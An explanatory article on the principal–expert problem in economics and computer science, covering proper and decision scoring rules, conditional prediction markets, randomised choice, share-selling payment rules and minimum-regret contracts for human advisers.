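# The principal–expert problem: how to pay for advice when only the chosen action is tested

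## Why paying for accurate forecasts can produce bad advice

The principal–expert problem is how to pay for advice. A decision maker, whom economists call the principal, must choose one of several actions and consults an expert who knows more than she does about where they lead. She follows his advice and sees the result of the action she takes, but never learns what the others would have led to. She therefore needs a payment scheme that makes it in the expert's interest to advise her honestly and, where good information takes work, to do that work. The problem overlaps with two older fields, the study of how to reward forecasters for accuracy and principal–agent theory, which concerns how to pay someone whose effort the employer cannot see. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, computer scientists at Duke University, studied it in two 2020 papers, *Decision Scoring Rules* and *Minimum-Regret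 Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*.

Paying the expert for accurate forecasts, though an obvious first idea, can produce bad advice. Researchers had worked out why about ten years before those papers.

### The firm and its adviser

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a company that could develop any one of several products. Its staff have the skills to carry out any of these projects but know little about the market, so management consults an expert at a nearby business school. For each project, he has a view of how likely the various outcomes are. Management has no such view and no way to check his.

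The firm first commits to a payment rule. The expert, who knows the rule, then makes his report. The firm picks the project that looks best according to the report. It later observes how that project turns out and pays the expert based on his report and the outcome.

The firm builds only one project. If the expert gives project 1 a 20% chance of success and the firm builds project 2 instead, nobody will learn whether 20% was right. His forecast was a conditional prediction, a forecast of what would happen if the firm took a given action. So an expert who wants to stop a project can do so with a false forecast, without being found out.

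A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the principal; for a firm, profit in dollars will often do. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A project with an even chance of earning $1 million or nothing has an expected utility of $500,000. The principal wants to choose the project with the highest expected utility. In the standard model, the expert cares only about his own expected pay. He has no favourite project and no outside interest in the decision, so the bad advice described below comes from a neutral adviser.

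### Proper scoring rules

Suppose first that the firm only wants to know how likely an event is and has no decision to make. A scoring rule is a formula that sets the forecaster's payment based on his stated probabilities and what actually happened. The simplest formula pays him in proportion to the probability he gave to the actual outcome, but this rewards him for exaggerating his confidence. If he believes that an event has a 70% chance, he earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average by saying so, and 0.7 by claiming to be certain it will happen.

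A scoring rule is proper if the forecaster maximises his expected pay by reporting his true probabilities, and strictly proper if any other report lowers his expected pay. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) points out that even a flat fee of $5 is proper. The second condition matters because a forecaster on a flat fee gains nothing by lying but also has no reason to be accurate.

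Two strictly proper scoring rules recur in this literature. The logarithmic score is ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. The Brier or quadratic score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is 2*p* minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities the forecaster stated. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) gives both in a general form that lets the payer multiply the score by any positive number and add a constant. Log scores are never positive, so a firm would add a base fee.

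Under both the log score and the Brier score, a forecaster maximizes his expected score by reporting the probability he believes. Suppose he believes an event has probability *q* and reports *p*. His expected log score is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its derivative with respect to *p* is *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is below *q*, zero when they are equal, and negative when *p* is above *q*. The derivative of his expected Brier score is 4(*q* − *p*), which changes sign at the same point.

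An honest forecaster earns more for predicting events that are more predictable. For an event with probability *q*, his expected Brier score is *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is 1 for a certain event and 0.5 for a coin toss. His expected log score is 0 for a certain event and −0.693 for a coin toss. This difference is harmless for a weather forecaster, who earns more in a desert than on a stormy coast but tells the truth in both places. The firm's expert is in a different position because his report determines which event he will have to predict.

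### Two projects

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm made this point in 2010 with a small example. The expert knows that project 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 and project 2 with probability 0.25. The firm wants success, so it asks for both probabilities and picks the project with the higher one. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, works through the example with the log score. A dishonest expert reports 0.2 for project 1 and the true 0.25 for project 2, so the firm picks project 2, and the expert gets a higher expected score than an honest one would. The Brier score gives the same result.

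| Expert's report (project 1, project 2) | Firm picks | True chance of success | Expected log score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25 (honest) | Project 1 | 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.5 |
| 0.2, 0.25 (project 1 understated) | Project 2 | 0.25 | −0.562 | 0.625 |

The expert can raise his expected pay by lying to talk the firm out of its best project. Suppose the firm pays $10,000 per point of log score and a success is worth $1 million. The lie raises his expected pay by about $1,300 and costs the firm $250,000. Paying more per point would only increase his gain from lying.

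A client who checked his track record would not catch him either. His 25% forecast for project 2 was correct, and if he advised a hundred firms this way, every forecast that anyone could test would be honest.

Oesterheld and Conitzer give an extreme version of the example. The best action makes all *m* possible outcomes equally likely, while a bad action is certain to lead to a bad outcome. Under the Brier score, the expert earns 2/*m* − 1/*m* = 1/*m* on average for an honest forecast of the best action, and 1 for an honest forecast of the bad one. With ten outcomes, the expert earns ten times as much by recommending the bad action.

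### What Othman and Sandholm proved

Othman and Sandholm showed that a large class of scoring rules cannot fix this problem. They considered the max decision rule, under which the principal always takes the action that looks best according to the report. Their standard of honesty, quasi-strict properness, is modest. It requires that the expert never gain by lying, and that he lose if he misstates the probabilities for the action the principal actually takes. He need not lose by misstating the probabilities for other actions. As Hudson restates the theorem, no symmetric scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper in combination with the max decision rule. A rule is symmetric if relabelling the outcomes leaves the score unchanged. For example, a forecaster who gives success an 80% chance and sees a success earns what he would have earned by giving failure an 80% chance and seeing a failure.

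When a project can only succeed or fail, the expert can steer the firm to any project with some chance of success by understating the chances of the others. He can then forecast honestly for that project, so he will choose the one whose honest forecast earns him the most. For his choice to match the firm's, his expected pay for an honest forecast would have to rise steadily with the chance of success. But under a symmetric rule, he expects to earn the same from a project with a 25% chance of success as from one with a 75% chance. If a symmetric rule never paid him less for a better project, his expected pay would have to be the same at every chance of success, and he would have no reason to be accurate.

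The theorem depends on its symmetry condition. Othman and Sandholm found an asymmetric rule that works: pay 2*p* − *p*² after a success and −*p*² after a failure, where *p* is the stated chance that the chosen project succeeds. An honest expert then expects 0.25 from project 1 and 0.0625 from project 2, so he recommends project 1. But the firm has to write into the contract which outcome it prefers and, with more than two outcomes, how much it values each. That may be easy for a company that measures outcomes in profit. Hudson wants to keep symmetry because a principal often cannot put numbers on everything she cares about, and gets around the theorem by making two forecasters compete. Paying the expert a share of the principal's utility is an asymmetric rule.

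Othman and Sandholm also found that no score, symmetric or not, is strictly proper if the principal chooses deterministically, because an expert has no reason to be careful about a forecast that nobody will test.

### Conditional prediction markets

These findings raised a problem for a proposal that the economist Robin Hanson had published in 1999. In a prediction market, traders bet on an event, and the price serves as a joint estimate of its probability. Hanson suggested opening one market for each action under consideration. The decision maker reads the prices, chooses an action, and cancels all bets on the others. In *Policy Markets*, Hanson gives the example of two sets of bets on whether the United States will go to war, one called off if Clinton is not elected and the other called off if he is. Voters can compare the two prices to see whether traders expect war to be more likely under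 Clinton. In *My Best Idea*, Hanson ranks this proposal above his other ideas for expected impact. He calls its application to government futarchy.

Many such markets pay each trader his score minus the score of the trader before him. The trader therefore wants the decision maker to choose the option whose forecast he has corrected most. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market forecasts are a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and a 2/5 chance for wind. A trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If he says so, the company invests in wind, the solar bets are void, and he earns nothing. If he also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, and he expects to gain 2/9 under the Brier score.

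This example depends on the liar trading last. If trading stayed open, someone who knew the true figure for wind could restore it, expect to earn 0.32, and leave the liar with a loss of the same size. A busy market with well-informed traders is therefore probably less vulnerable to such lies than the example suggests. But someone always trades last, and Othman and Sandholm proved that with the max decision rule, no scoring rule makes honest forecasting the best policy for every trader.

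### Choosing at random

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) offers a remedy. The principal collects forecasts for all the actions and then chooses one at random. She can make the action that looks best much more likely to be chosen, but every action must have some chance. She scores the forecast for the chosen action with an ordinary strictly proper scoring rule, then divides the score by the probability she had given that action.

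Write *d*(*a*) for the probability of drawing action *a*, and *S*(*a*) for the expected score of the forecast about *a* if she takes it. The expert's expected pay is the sum, over all actions, of

*d*(*a*) × *S*(*a*) / *d*(*a*) = *S*(*a*).

The probabilities cancel in the expert's expected payment, so he expects to earn what he would if the principal could try every action and score every forecast, and he gains nothing by changing the lottery's odds.

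Suppose the firm in the two-project example takes the better-looking project nine times in ten. An honest expert expects a score of −0.693 for project 1 and −0.562 for project 2, or −1.255 in total. If he instead reports 0.2 for project 1, his expected score for that forecast drops to −0.916 and his total to −1.479. The lie still diverts the firm to project 2 most of the time, but it now lowers his expected score.

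Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question they think he is unlikely to mark. To prevent this, he must give every question some chance of being marked and give the rarely marked ones proportionally more weight.

The lottery must give every action some chance of being chosen. If two experts disagree only about an action that the principal never takes, both expect the same pay from any given report, so the same report is best for both. But their honest reports differ, so the payment cannot make each expert prefer his own. With a single expert there are exceptions to this requirement, though Chen and colleagues doubt they are useful in practice.

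Accepting the lottery gives the principal two advantages. She learns the full range of likely outcomes for every action, including those she would reject, and she can run conditional markets in which each trader does best on any given forecast by stating his beliefs. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) showed that traders in such markets can also trade securities, with the same expected payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that the lottery has both advantages over their own approach.

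The firm may owe a very large payment when the lottery selects an unlikely action, because the score for an action taken once in 1,000 times is multiplied by 1,000. Suppose the firm pays $10,000 per point of Brier score and gives project 2 a one-in-a-thousand chance. If the lottery selects project 2 and the project fails, an honest expert earns 0.875 points, and the multiplier raises his pay from $8,750 to $8.75 million. His expected pay is the same as before, but Chen and colleagues prove that the market operator's worst-case loss grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero.

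People on the forum LessWrong have argued over whether anyone could afford such stakes. The post *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes that a decision maker choose at random 0.1% of the time and void all bets otherwise. (The "flaw" is that conditional prices may reflect what is correlated with a decision rather than what it causes.) A sponsor who would normally spend $10,000 to attract traders must then promise $10 million for the cases where bets count, which the author thinks an insurer would cover for about $10,010. Commenters objected that traders would want more than a thousandfold payout for work that earns nothing 999 times in 1,000, and that the money they tie up could earn interest elsewhere. One suggested running 1,000 markets together and voiding all but one at random, so that the same money could back bets in all of them.

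Even with insurance, the principal must sometimes take an action she has just learned is bad. This is a rare nuisance with projects 1 and 2, but no one would give patients a drug that is forecast to kill them, and an expert who foresees this has no reason to forecast carefully for that drug. Hudson raises this commitment problem and adds that the formula requires the exact probabilities with which people choose, which they may not know. When the expert is a machine-learning system, very small probabilities also require very large amounts of training data. Oesterheld and Conitzer find that a principal should never randomise if she wants to limit her worst-case shortfall relative to what she could achieve if she controlled the expert and knew what he could find out. For a principal with a single expert, Chen and colleagues themselves suggest the simpler approach of asking him which action to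 take and giving him a percentage of the profit.

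## Payment rules that reward an honest recommendation

An expert who gets a percentage of the profit wants the firm to choose its best project, but he has no reason to report his forecast accurately. If he recommends project 1 and expects it to earn $500,000, he loses nothing by telling management to expect $2 million. The firm may also need an honest figure to decide how many people to hire or how much to borrow. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out how much of his forecast a principal can get the expert to report honestly while still giving him reason to recommend the best project.

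In the simplest version of the model, the principal has no information. The expert recommends one action and forecasts the outcome of that action alone. The principal pays him by a decision scoring rule, a formula that depends on his forecast and the actual outcome. His recommendation is honest if no other action has a higher expected utility for the principal, given his beliefs. The rule is proper if no report earns him more on average than an honest recommendation with an honest forecast.

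A flat fee is also proper in this sense, so the principal will want a stricter rule. A rule is strict for the recommendation if the expert earns less whenever he recommends an inferior action. It is strict for the expected utility if he earns less whenever he misstates the principal's expected utility. A linear contract, which gives him a fixed fraction of the principal's utility and nothing else, is strict only for the recommendation. No proper rule is strict for the whole forecast when there are more than two possible levels of utility, though that would be ideal.

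### Why only the expected utility is for sale

Suppose a safe project is certain to earn $500,000, and a gamble has an even chance of earning $1 million or nothing. A firm that cares about expected profit values them equally. Oesterheld and Conitzer first prove that a proper rule must pay the expert the same amount, on average, for honest advice about either project.

Suppose the rule paid $10,000 for the safe project and $8,000 for the gamble. If the gamble's chance of success rose slightly, say to 50.1%, it would be worth $501,000 and the firm should prefer it. But the expert would still expect only about $8,000 for an honest forecast of it, so he would recommend the safe project. If the rule favoured the gamble instead, he would recommend it even if its chance fell to 49.9%, when the firm should prefer the safe project. This argument requires the expert's pay to change smoothly with the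 odds. Under a proper rule it does, because if pay jumped at some point, an expert just on the lower-paid side would report odds on the higher-paid side and collect nearly all of the difference.

The second step concerns a lie that leaves the expected profit unchanged. The expert knows the project is the safe one but reports a 50% chance of $500,000, a 25% chance of $1 million and a 25% chance of nothing. This false forecast is an equal mixture of the safe project and the gamble, and all three have an expected profit of $500,000. *V* denotes what the expert earns for honest advice about any project with that expected profit.

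- If the false forecast were true, reporting it would earn *V*.
- That *V* is the average of what the same report earns when the project is safe and what it earns when the project is the gamble.
- Neither of these amounts can exceed *V*, because an honest report would earn *V* in each case and the rule is proper.
- Two amounts that average *V* without exceeding it must both equal *V*.

So an expert who knows that the project cannot fail can announce a 25% chance that it will earn nothing, without losing any pay. The general proof works the same way, treating the false forecast as a mixture of the true one and some third forecast with the same expected utility. A principal therefore cannot give the expert a strict incentive to be honest about the variance of her profits or the chance of a loss. Nor can his pay differ between two outcomes that she values equally.

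The theorem requires three conditions. First, the false forecast must give some chance to every outcome that the expert considers possible. Otherwise, a proper rule may fine him if something happens that he had called impossible, though he can avoid the fine by calling everything possible. Second, the expected utility must lie strictly between the best and the worst possible, because at either end there is no slightly better or slightly worse gamble to compare. Third, pay must be a single number, because if an expert cared about money first and about his reputation only to break ties, the principal could reward his forecast with reputation.

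A firm may also accept a rule that is nearly proper. Suppose it pays the expert 1% of the profit plus $100 per point of Brier score. Whichever project he recommends, he does best by reporting the full distribution honestly. His expected Brier score for an honest forecast lies between 0 and 1, so recommending a more predictable project can raise his expected pay from the score by at most $100. He will therefore not sacrifice more than $10,000 of the firm's expected profit to recommend one. A firm choosing between million-dollar projects may accept a loss of that size in exchange for a forecast.

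The restriction comes from the principal's own preferences. Chen and colleagues considered principals who may not rank probability distributions by expected utility. They showed that, a technical condition aside, a rule that elicits the preferred action exists only if a convex function can represent the ranking. Convexity means that a mixture of two distributions is never worth more than the average of their separate values. If the function is strictly convex, so that a true mixture is always worth less than this average, the principal can also give the expert a strict incentive to report the whole distribution. The sum of the squared probabilities is strictly convex, and it equals what an honest forecaster expects to earn under the Brier score. The Brier score would therefore suit a principal who wanted only predictability.

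Expected utility does not have this property, because it values a mixture of distributions at exactly the average of their values. Chen and colleagues left open whether the principal could elicit the full distribution in cases that their strict condition does not cover. Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem answers this question for expected utility. If a project can only succeed or fail, its expected utility determines both probabilities, so the firm learns the full distribution. With three or more levels of profit, the firm learns only the average.

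### Why pay must follow a straight line

For any given report, a proper rule must also pay the expert a constant plus a fixed amount per unit of utility obtained, which makes the payment an affine function of utility. The amount per unit cannot be negative, or he would recommend the worst action.

This follows from the equal-pay result. Take two projects with an expected profit of $500,000 that are identical except that where one would earn $400,000, the other has an even chance of earning $300,000 or $500,000. The expert reports the same expected profit for both and must expect the same pay. So the pay for a profit of $400,000 must be the average of the pay for $300,000 and for $500,000. A payment formula that satisfies this condition everywhere is a straight line.

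Many ordinary bonus schemes are not linear in profit. In their paper on contracts, Oesterheld and Conitzer give the example of an expert whose pay is proportional to the exponential of the principal's utility. If utility is profit in millions of dollars, a certain $1 million earns him 2.72 points. An even chance of $1.8 million or nothing earns him 3.52 on average, although it is worth only $900,000 to the firm. A bonus that starts only above a profit target also encourages him to recommend risky options, and a cap on his bonus makes him too cautious.

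### Selling shares at a rising price

The slope and the constant may both depend on the expert's report. They can be interpreted in terms of shares that each pay the expert $1 per unit of the principal's utility. The slope is the number of shares he holds, and the constant accounts for what he paid for them. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, outside the edge cases, every proper rule amounts to giving or selling the expert shares from a fixed price list on which each further share costs at least as much as the last.

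The expert buys shares until the next one would cost more than he expects it to pay. A share's expected payout is the principal's expected utility, so the price at which he stops reveals that utility. Reporting an expected utility of *r* is shorthand for asking to buy every share priced below *r*. The price list must not depend on which action he recommends. Otherwise, he might favour a worse action because its shares were cheaper. As long as he holds some shares, he strictly prefers the best action.

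A linear contract is the special case in which the expert receives a fixed number of shares and cannot trade. If the firm also offered him a block of shares at a single price, it would learn only whether he thought a share was worth more or less than that price. The firm must raise the price continuously to learn exactly how much he thinks a share is worth.

In symbols, let *μ* be the true expected utility and *F*(*μ*) what an honest expert expects to earn. A rule is proper if *F* is convex and never falls as *μ* rises, and if an expert who reports *r* expects

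*F*(*r*) + *f*(*r*) × (*μ* − *r*),

where *f*(*r*), the number of shares, is the slope of *F* at *r*. Each report gives the expert a straight line that touches the curve *F* at *r*. A convex curve lies on or above all such lines, so he can do no better than to choose the one that touches it at *μ*. This is an application of a more general result in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012), which covers any problem where the expected payment is affine in what the informed party knows.

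The simplest rule that is strict for both the recommendation and the expected utility sets the price of each share equal to the number already sold. The expert can buy fractions of a share, so *r* shares cost him *r*²/2 in all. If the principal obtains utility *y*, his pay is

*r* × *y* − *r*²/2.

His expected payment is *rμ* − *r*²/2. Its derivative with respect to *r* is *μ* − *r*, which is positive when *r* is below *μ* and negative when *r* is above it. He therefore does best by reporting *r* = *μ*, which earns him *μ*²/2 on average. An error in the report lowers this by half the square of the error. Because *μ*²/2 grows with *μ*, he also wants to recommend the action with the highest expected utility.

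In the two-project example, if success is worth 1 and failure 0, honest advice earns the expert 0.125 for project 1 and about 0.031 for project 2.

| Recommendation and reported expected utility | Pay after success | Pay after failure | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1, 0.5 (honest) | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0.125 |
| Project 1, 0.8 (overstated) | 0.48 | −0.32 | 0.08 |
| Project 2, 0.25 (inferior project, true forecast) | 0.219 | −0.031 | 0.031 |
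| Project 2, 0.5 (inferior project, overstated) | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0 |

Doubling these payments gives the asymmetric rule that Othman and Sandholm found for projects that succeed or fail. The share-selling version works for any number of outcomes. The expert owes the firm money when a project fails, but adding a base fee of 0.5 would ensure he never has to pay.

The formula can reward a worse recommendation if expected utility can be negative. An expert choosing between actions with expected losses of 1 and 2 could earn more by recommending the second and reporting −2, which amounts to holding a negative number of shares. The principal can prevent this by measuring utility from the worst possible outcome, so that *y* is never below zero.

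A rising price, unlike a linear contract, can also lead the expert to prefer information that is irrelevant to the decision. Suppose the firm can launch either of two versions of a product, each worth 0.7 on current information. One study would show which version is worth 0.72 and which 0.68. Another would show whether the market is large, making both versions worth 1.0, or small, making both worth 0.4, with equal chances. Only the study of the versions can improve the decision. Under the quadratic rule, it raises the expert's expected pay from 0.245 to 0.259, but the market study raises it to 0.29 because it lets him forecast better. If he can carry out only one, he picks the market study. Under a linear contract, only the study of the versions would raise his expected pay. Oesterheld and Conitzer report that linear contracts are the only rules that reward honest recommendations without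 ever leading the expert to prefer irrelevant information to relevant information. A firm that uses a rising price to get an estimate of its profits has to weigh the value of that estimate against the risk that the expert will choose the wrong study.

All these rules assume that the expert cares only about his average pay. Chen and colleagues consider this reasonable when the sums are small relative to his wealth. An expert who dislikes risk would rather hold shares in a safe project than in a slightly better risky one. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a known correction for forecasts. If the payer knows how the forecaster values money, she can choose payments whose value to him equals the original score. For example, if the value of a payment to him is its square root, she pays him the square of the score. The same correction would work for recommendations,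 but few principals know their adviser's attitude to risk that precisely.

### Several experts

A firm may have one adviser who knows the market and another who knows the production costs. To combine the advisers' knowledge, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume a common prior, which means that before anyone sees private evidence, the experts and the principal agree on how likely each combination of evidence is and what each action would then lead to. The experts differ only in the evidence they have seen, and anyone who saw all of it would know the best action.

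A payment scheme is called truthful if it has a Nash equilibrium in which the principal takes the best action given everyone's evidence. In a Nash equilibrium, no expert can gain by changing only his own behaviour.

1. Each expert reports his own evidence. For every combination of evidence that the others might have, he also reports how likely it is, which action would then be best and what utility to expect.
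2. The principal looks up the entry in each expert's list that matches what the others reported. The market specialist may have written "if costs are low, project 1; if they are high, project 2", and the engineer reports low costs.
3. This gives one recommendation per expert. The principal follows the majority and breaks ties arbitrarily.
4. She pays each expert by a proper decision scoring rule, extended to cover the different cases in his list.

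If the other experts are honest, an expert who lies about his evidence can only lead them to worse recommendations, which lowers the value of his own shares. It is therefore an equilibrium for everyone to be honest, though there may be other equilibria.

Other truthful schemes exist, but Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that they face the same limits whenever the other experts' evidence leaves open every belief an expert might hold. His pay must then itself follow a proper decision scoring rule because, with the others' behaviour fixed, he is like a single expert whose information could still change the decision in any direction. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that this condition is extreme, since experts can usually rule out some absurd reports, but consider it a useful model.

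So no expert may profit if the project fails. In most financial markets, a trader who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it short, taking a position that gains when the price falls. An adviser who had sold the firm's shares short would want it to choose a bad project, and could recommend one if he alone knew it was bad. A pessimist can still express his view by buying few shares. The principal can also give each expert some shares at the start and let him sell them back, as long as his holding never falls below zero. The firm would also need to stop experts from betting against it elsewhere.

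As a further consequence, experts with useless information still get paid. Prediction markets pay traders for correcting the forecast, but decision scoring rules cannot pay experts for how much they change the principal's mind. Suppose the firm already believes that project 1 is worth 0.5 and project 2 is worth 0.25. One expert's evidence confirms this. Another expert's evidence shows that project 1 is worthless and project 2 is worth 0.5, which keeps the firm from choosing project 1. Both honestly report an expected utility of 0.5, so if they have the same beliefs about the other experts' evidence, both must expect the same pay. Under the quadratic rule, each expects 0.125.

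The principal can reduce this problem by deciding in advance how many shares to give each expert, in proportion to what she would pay for access to his evidence. An expert known to have nothing useful to add could receive none. But the principal has to know who is likely to have valuable information, and she may be hiring experts because she cannot judge that.

These limits do not apply to an expert who has no influence over the choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a case with two experts. Expert 1 has an even chance of learning which action is best, and otherwise learns nothing. Expert 2 always knows the probabilities of every outcome for every action. If expert 1 makes a recommendation, the principal always follows it, pays him in proportion to her utility, and pays expert 2 the Brier score for forecasting the result. Expert 2 can reveal the whole distribution honestly because he cannot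 influence the principal to choose a more predictable action. If expert 1 makes no recommendation, the principal follows expert 2's advice and pays him by a proper decision scoring rule.

A firm could arrange something similar by hiring one adviser to choose the project and another to forecast its results. It would get an honest recommendation and a full forecast, but the forecaster's knowledge would not improve the choice. In Hudson's scheme, two experts each forecast every action, and their scores sum to zero. For each action, the principal believes whichever forecast she likes better. If one expert understates a good project and his rival describes it accurately, she believes the rival. Neither expert gains an advantage over the other from a more predictable project. Hudson's scheme requires the two experts to have the same beliefs, whereas separate advisers for the choice and the forecast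 can each be honest even if they know different things.

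## How large the expert's share should be

A proper decision scoring rule makes honest advice the expert's best choice even if it pays him very little. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a trillionth of the principal's profit would be enough, which is a ten-thousandth of a cent on a project that earns $1 million. An expert who already knows which project is best has no reason to lie, but nobody would do market research for such a sum. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, they add the cost of research to the model and ask how large the payments should be.

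### A principal who does not know the costs

The expert can carry out one of several studies, or none, and each study takes money or effort. The principal does not know which studies are open to him or what they cost. She also cannot see which one he did or check his evidence. If she could observe his costs, she could reimburse them and add a small bonus tied to her net gain.

One approach is to give the principal a prior (probabilities for how useful and costly the available information might be) and look for the contract that does best on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer object that she often has no practical way to form a prior, and that even with one, the best contract may be too hard to compute.

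The baseline for utility is what the principal would expect if she chose without advice. Suppose a firm expects $400,000 from the project it would pick on its own, and would expect $500,000 from the project it would pick after a study. The study is then worth $100,000. An expert with a half share gets half of whatever the project earns above $400,000, and owes the firm half of any shortfall. The firm therefore has to know what it would expect to earn without advice.

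The benchmark, called the first-best, is what the principal could get if she controlled the expert and knew what information he could obtain and at what cost. She would order the study whose value exceeds its cost by the most, pay that cost and keep the rest. Her regret is the first-best minus what she gets after paying the expert. Oesterheld and Conitzer look for the contract that minimizes her worst-case regret over all possible studies and costs.

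A ratio, such as the fraction of the first-best that a contract guarantees, would not work as the measure. If a study is worth 100 and costs 99, the first-best leaves the principal 1. If the contract pays the expert less than 99, he won't do the study and she gets nothing. If it pays him 99, she keeps only 1 out of 100 when the study turns out to be free. The cost can be arbitrarily close to the value, so no contract guarantees any positive fraction. Under regret, missing the study that costs 99 counts as a loss of only 1.

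### Why a single expert should get half

Let *v* be the value of the first-best information before costs, and *α* the expert's share. In the table, *v* = 100 and only one study is available.

| Expert's share | Cost of the study | Does he do it? | First-best | Principal gets | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0 | Yes | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| One half | 49 | Yes | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| One half | 51 | No | 49 | 0 | 49 |
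| One tenth | 0 | Yes | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| One tenth | 11 | No | 89 | 0 | 89 |

When information is free, the principal pays the expert *αv* that she would have kept in the first-best. When it costs just over *αv*, the expert doesn't get it, and the principal loses nearly (1 − *α*)*v*. Raising *α* increases the first loss and reduces the second. The larger of the two is smallest when *α* = 1 − *α*, so the best share is 1/2 and the regret is *v*/2.

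The expert may also have a choice of studies. With a half share, he nets 1 from the study that costs 49. If he could instead do a free study worth 2.1, he would net 1.05, so he would choose it. The principal would also get 1.05, compared with the first-best of 51, so the regret would be 49.95.

No set of studies can push her regret above *v*/2. Let *c* be the cost of the first-best study, and let *w* be the value of the study the expert actually does. With a half share, he could have cleared *v*/2 − *c* from the first-best study. His actual pay, *w*/2, must be at least that much. The principal gets the same amount as he does, *w*/2, so her regret is at most

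(*v* − *c*) − (*v*/2 − *c*) = *v*/2.

The cost cancels, which is why she does not need to know it.

No other contract has a better worst case. Under any payment rule, the expert expects some extra pay *W* for doing a study worth *v* rather than reporting that he found nothing. *W* cannot depend on the study's cost, because the principal never sees that cost. If *W* is *v*/2 or more, she pays at least *v*/2 for a study that costs the expert nothing. If *W* is less than *v*/2, he will decline a study whose cost lies between *W* and *v*/2, even though the first-best would have brought her more than *v*/2. This argument assumes that an expert who honestly reports no findings does not expect to lose money.

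The half share is also the only contract that reaches the bound. To reach it, a rule must pay exactly *v*/2 on average for every study worth *v*, however the profits are distributed. A rule that pays the same on average for all distributions with the same mean must again be a straight-line function of profit. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this remains true even if the principal knows *v* in advance, so asking for a forecast as well as a recommendation does not improve her guarantee.

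### Several experts

When there are *n* experts, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that they know one another's options and costs and combine their findings in a joint report. The principal pays each expert according to that report and the outcome. The best contract gives each expert 1/(*n* + 1) of the principal's utility, which leaves her the same share.

The same reasoning applies to *n* experts. If each has a share *α*, free information costs the principal *nαv*. If only one expert can find anything useful and his study costs just over *αv*, he will not do it, and she loses nearly (1 − *α*)*v*. The two losses are equal when *α* = 1/(*n* + 1), which gives a worst-case regret of *nv*/(*n* + 1). That is two thirds of *v* for two experts and nine tenths for nine. She has to give away so much because any of the experts might be the only one worth motivating, and each share must be large enough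 for that case.

For two or more experts, the bound applies only to the Nash equilibrium that is best for the principal. Suppose two studies cost 1 each and are worth 100 together but nothing separately. No contract of this kind can rule out the outcome in which each expert expects the other to do nothing, neither does his study, and the principal loses 98.

However, there is always an equilibrium that meets the bound. If two experts hold a third each, one such equilibrium is the combination of studies with the highest value of *v* minus three times the total cost. When one expert changes his study, this figure changes by three times the change in his profit, so at its maximum neither expert can gain by changing alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that in any equilibrium that misses the bound, every expert is worse off than he would be under the first-best plan. Experts who talk to each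 other would therefore want to leave such an equilibrium, though one of them may also want to abandon the first-best plan.

### Unequal pay for identical experts

A principal who chooses her experts carefully can do better. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider three restrictions:

- All the experts have access to the same information, though each can do only one study.
- The principal knows a limit on how much the costs of different studies can vary.
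- Each expert's contribution is either indispensable or redundant, so removing it destroys the whole value of the advice or none of it. This might suit a firm that may not start a project until the research is complete.

If all studies cost the same, the best contract for two experts gives 40% to one and 20% to the other, even though the principal can't tell them apart. The worst-case regret falls from two thirds of *v* to 0.6*v*. The table compares this contract with equal shares, again for *v* = 100.

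| Situation | Regret with a third each | Regret with 40% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Information is free | 67 | 60 |
| One study is enough, and costs just over the larger share | 67 | 60 |
| Both studies are necessary, and each costs just over the smaller share | 33 | 60 |

With equal shares, the case where both studies are necessary is far from the worst. If each costs just over 33, the first-best is worth only about 33, so little is lost when the experts decline. The principal can therefore cut one expert's share, even though she may lose more joint projects. She uses part of the saving to raise the other's share, so that he will take on more expensive studies alone, and keeps the rest. It does not matter which expert gets more. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the economist Eyal Winter found in 2004 that the best way to reward a team can require treating identical members differently.

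For larger groups, the *j*-th expert gets 1/*j* times the largest share. With ten experts, the shares run from about 25% down to 2.5%, and the bound is 75% of *v* instead of 91%.

### Research that cannot change the decision

Linear contracts also keep the expert from preferring irrelevant research, whereas a rising share price can lead him to do a study that is worth nothing to the firm. In the two-project example, suppose project 1's chance of success is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, and a study would show which. Project 2's chance is 0.25, so the firm would choose project 1 either way.

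The quadratic rule pays an honest expert, on average, half the square of the expected utility. He therefore expects 0.125 without the study and either 0.045 or 0.245 with it, an average of 0.145. He will do the study if it costs him less than 0.02, and the firm will then pay him 0.02 more on average for information it cannot use. Under a linear contract, his expected pay is the same with or without the study.

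Any rule for selling shares at a rising price has this problem, because the expert's expected pay curves upward, so good news raises it more than equally bad news lowers it.

### Debts, withdrawals and large payments

An expert with a half share can end up owing money. If the firm expected to earn $400,000 without advice and its project earns nothing, he owes half the shortfall, or $200,000. Many contracts must respect limited liability, meaning the expert never pays the principal. The expert may also want to withdraw once he has done his research. If he learns that the market is poor and even the best project is now worth only $300,000, he expects to owe $50,000 for reporting this.

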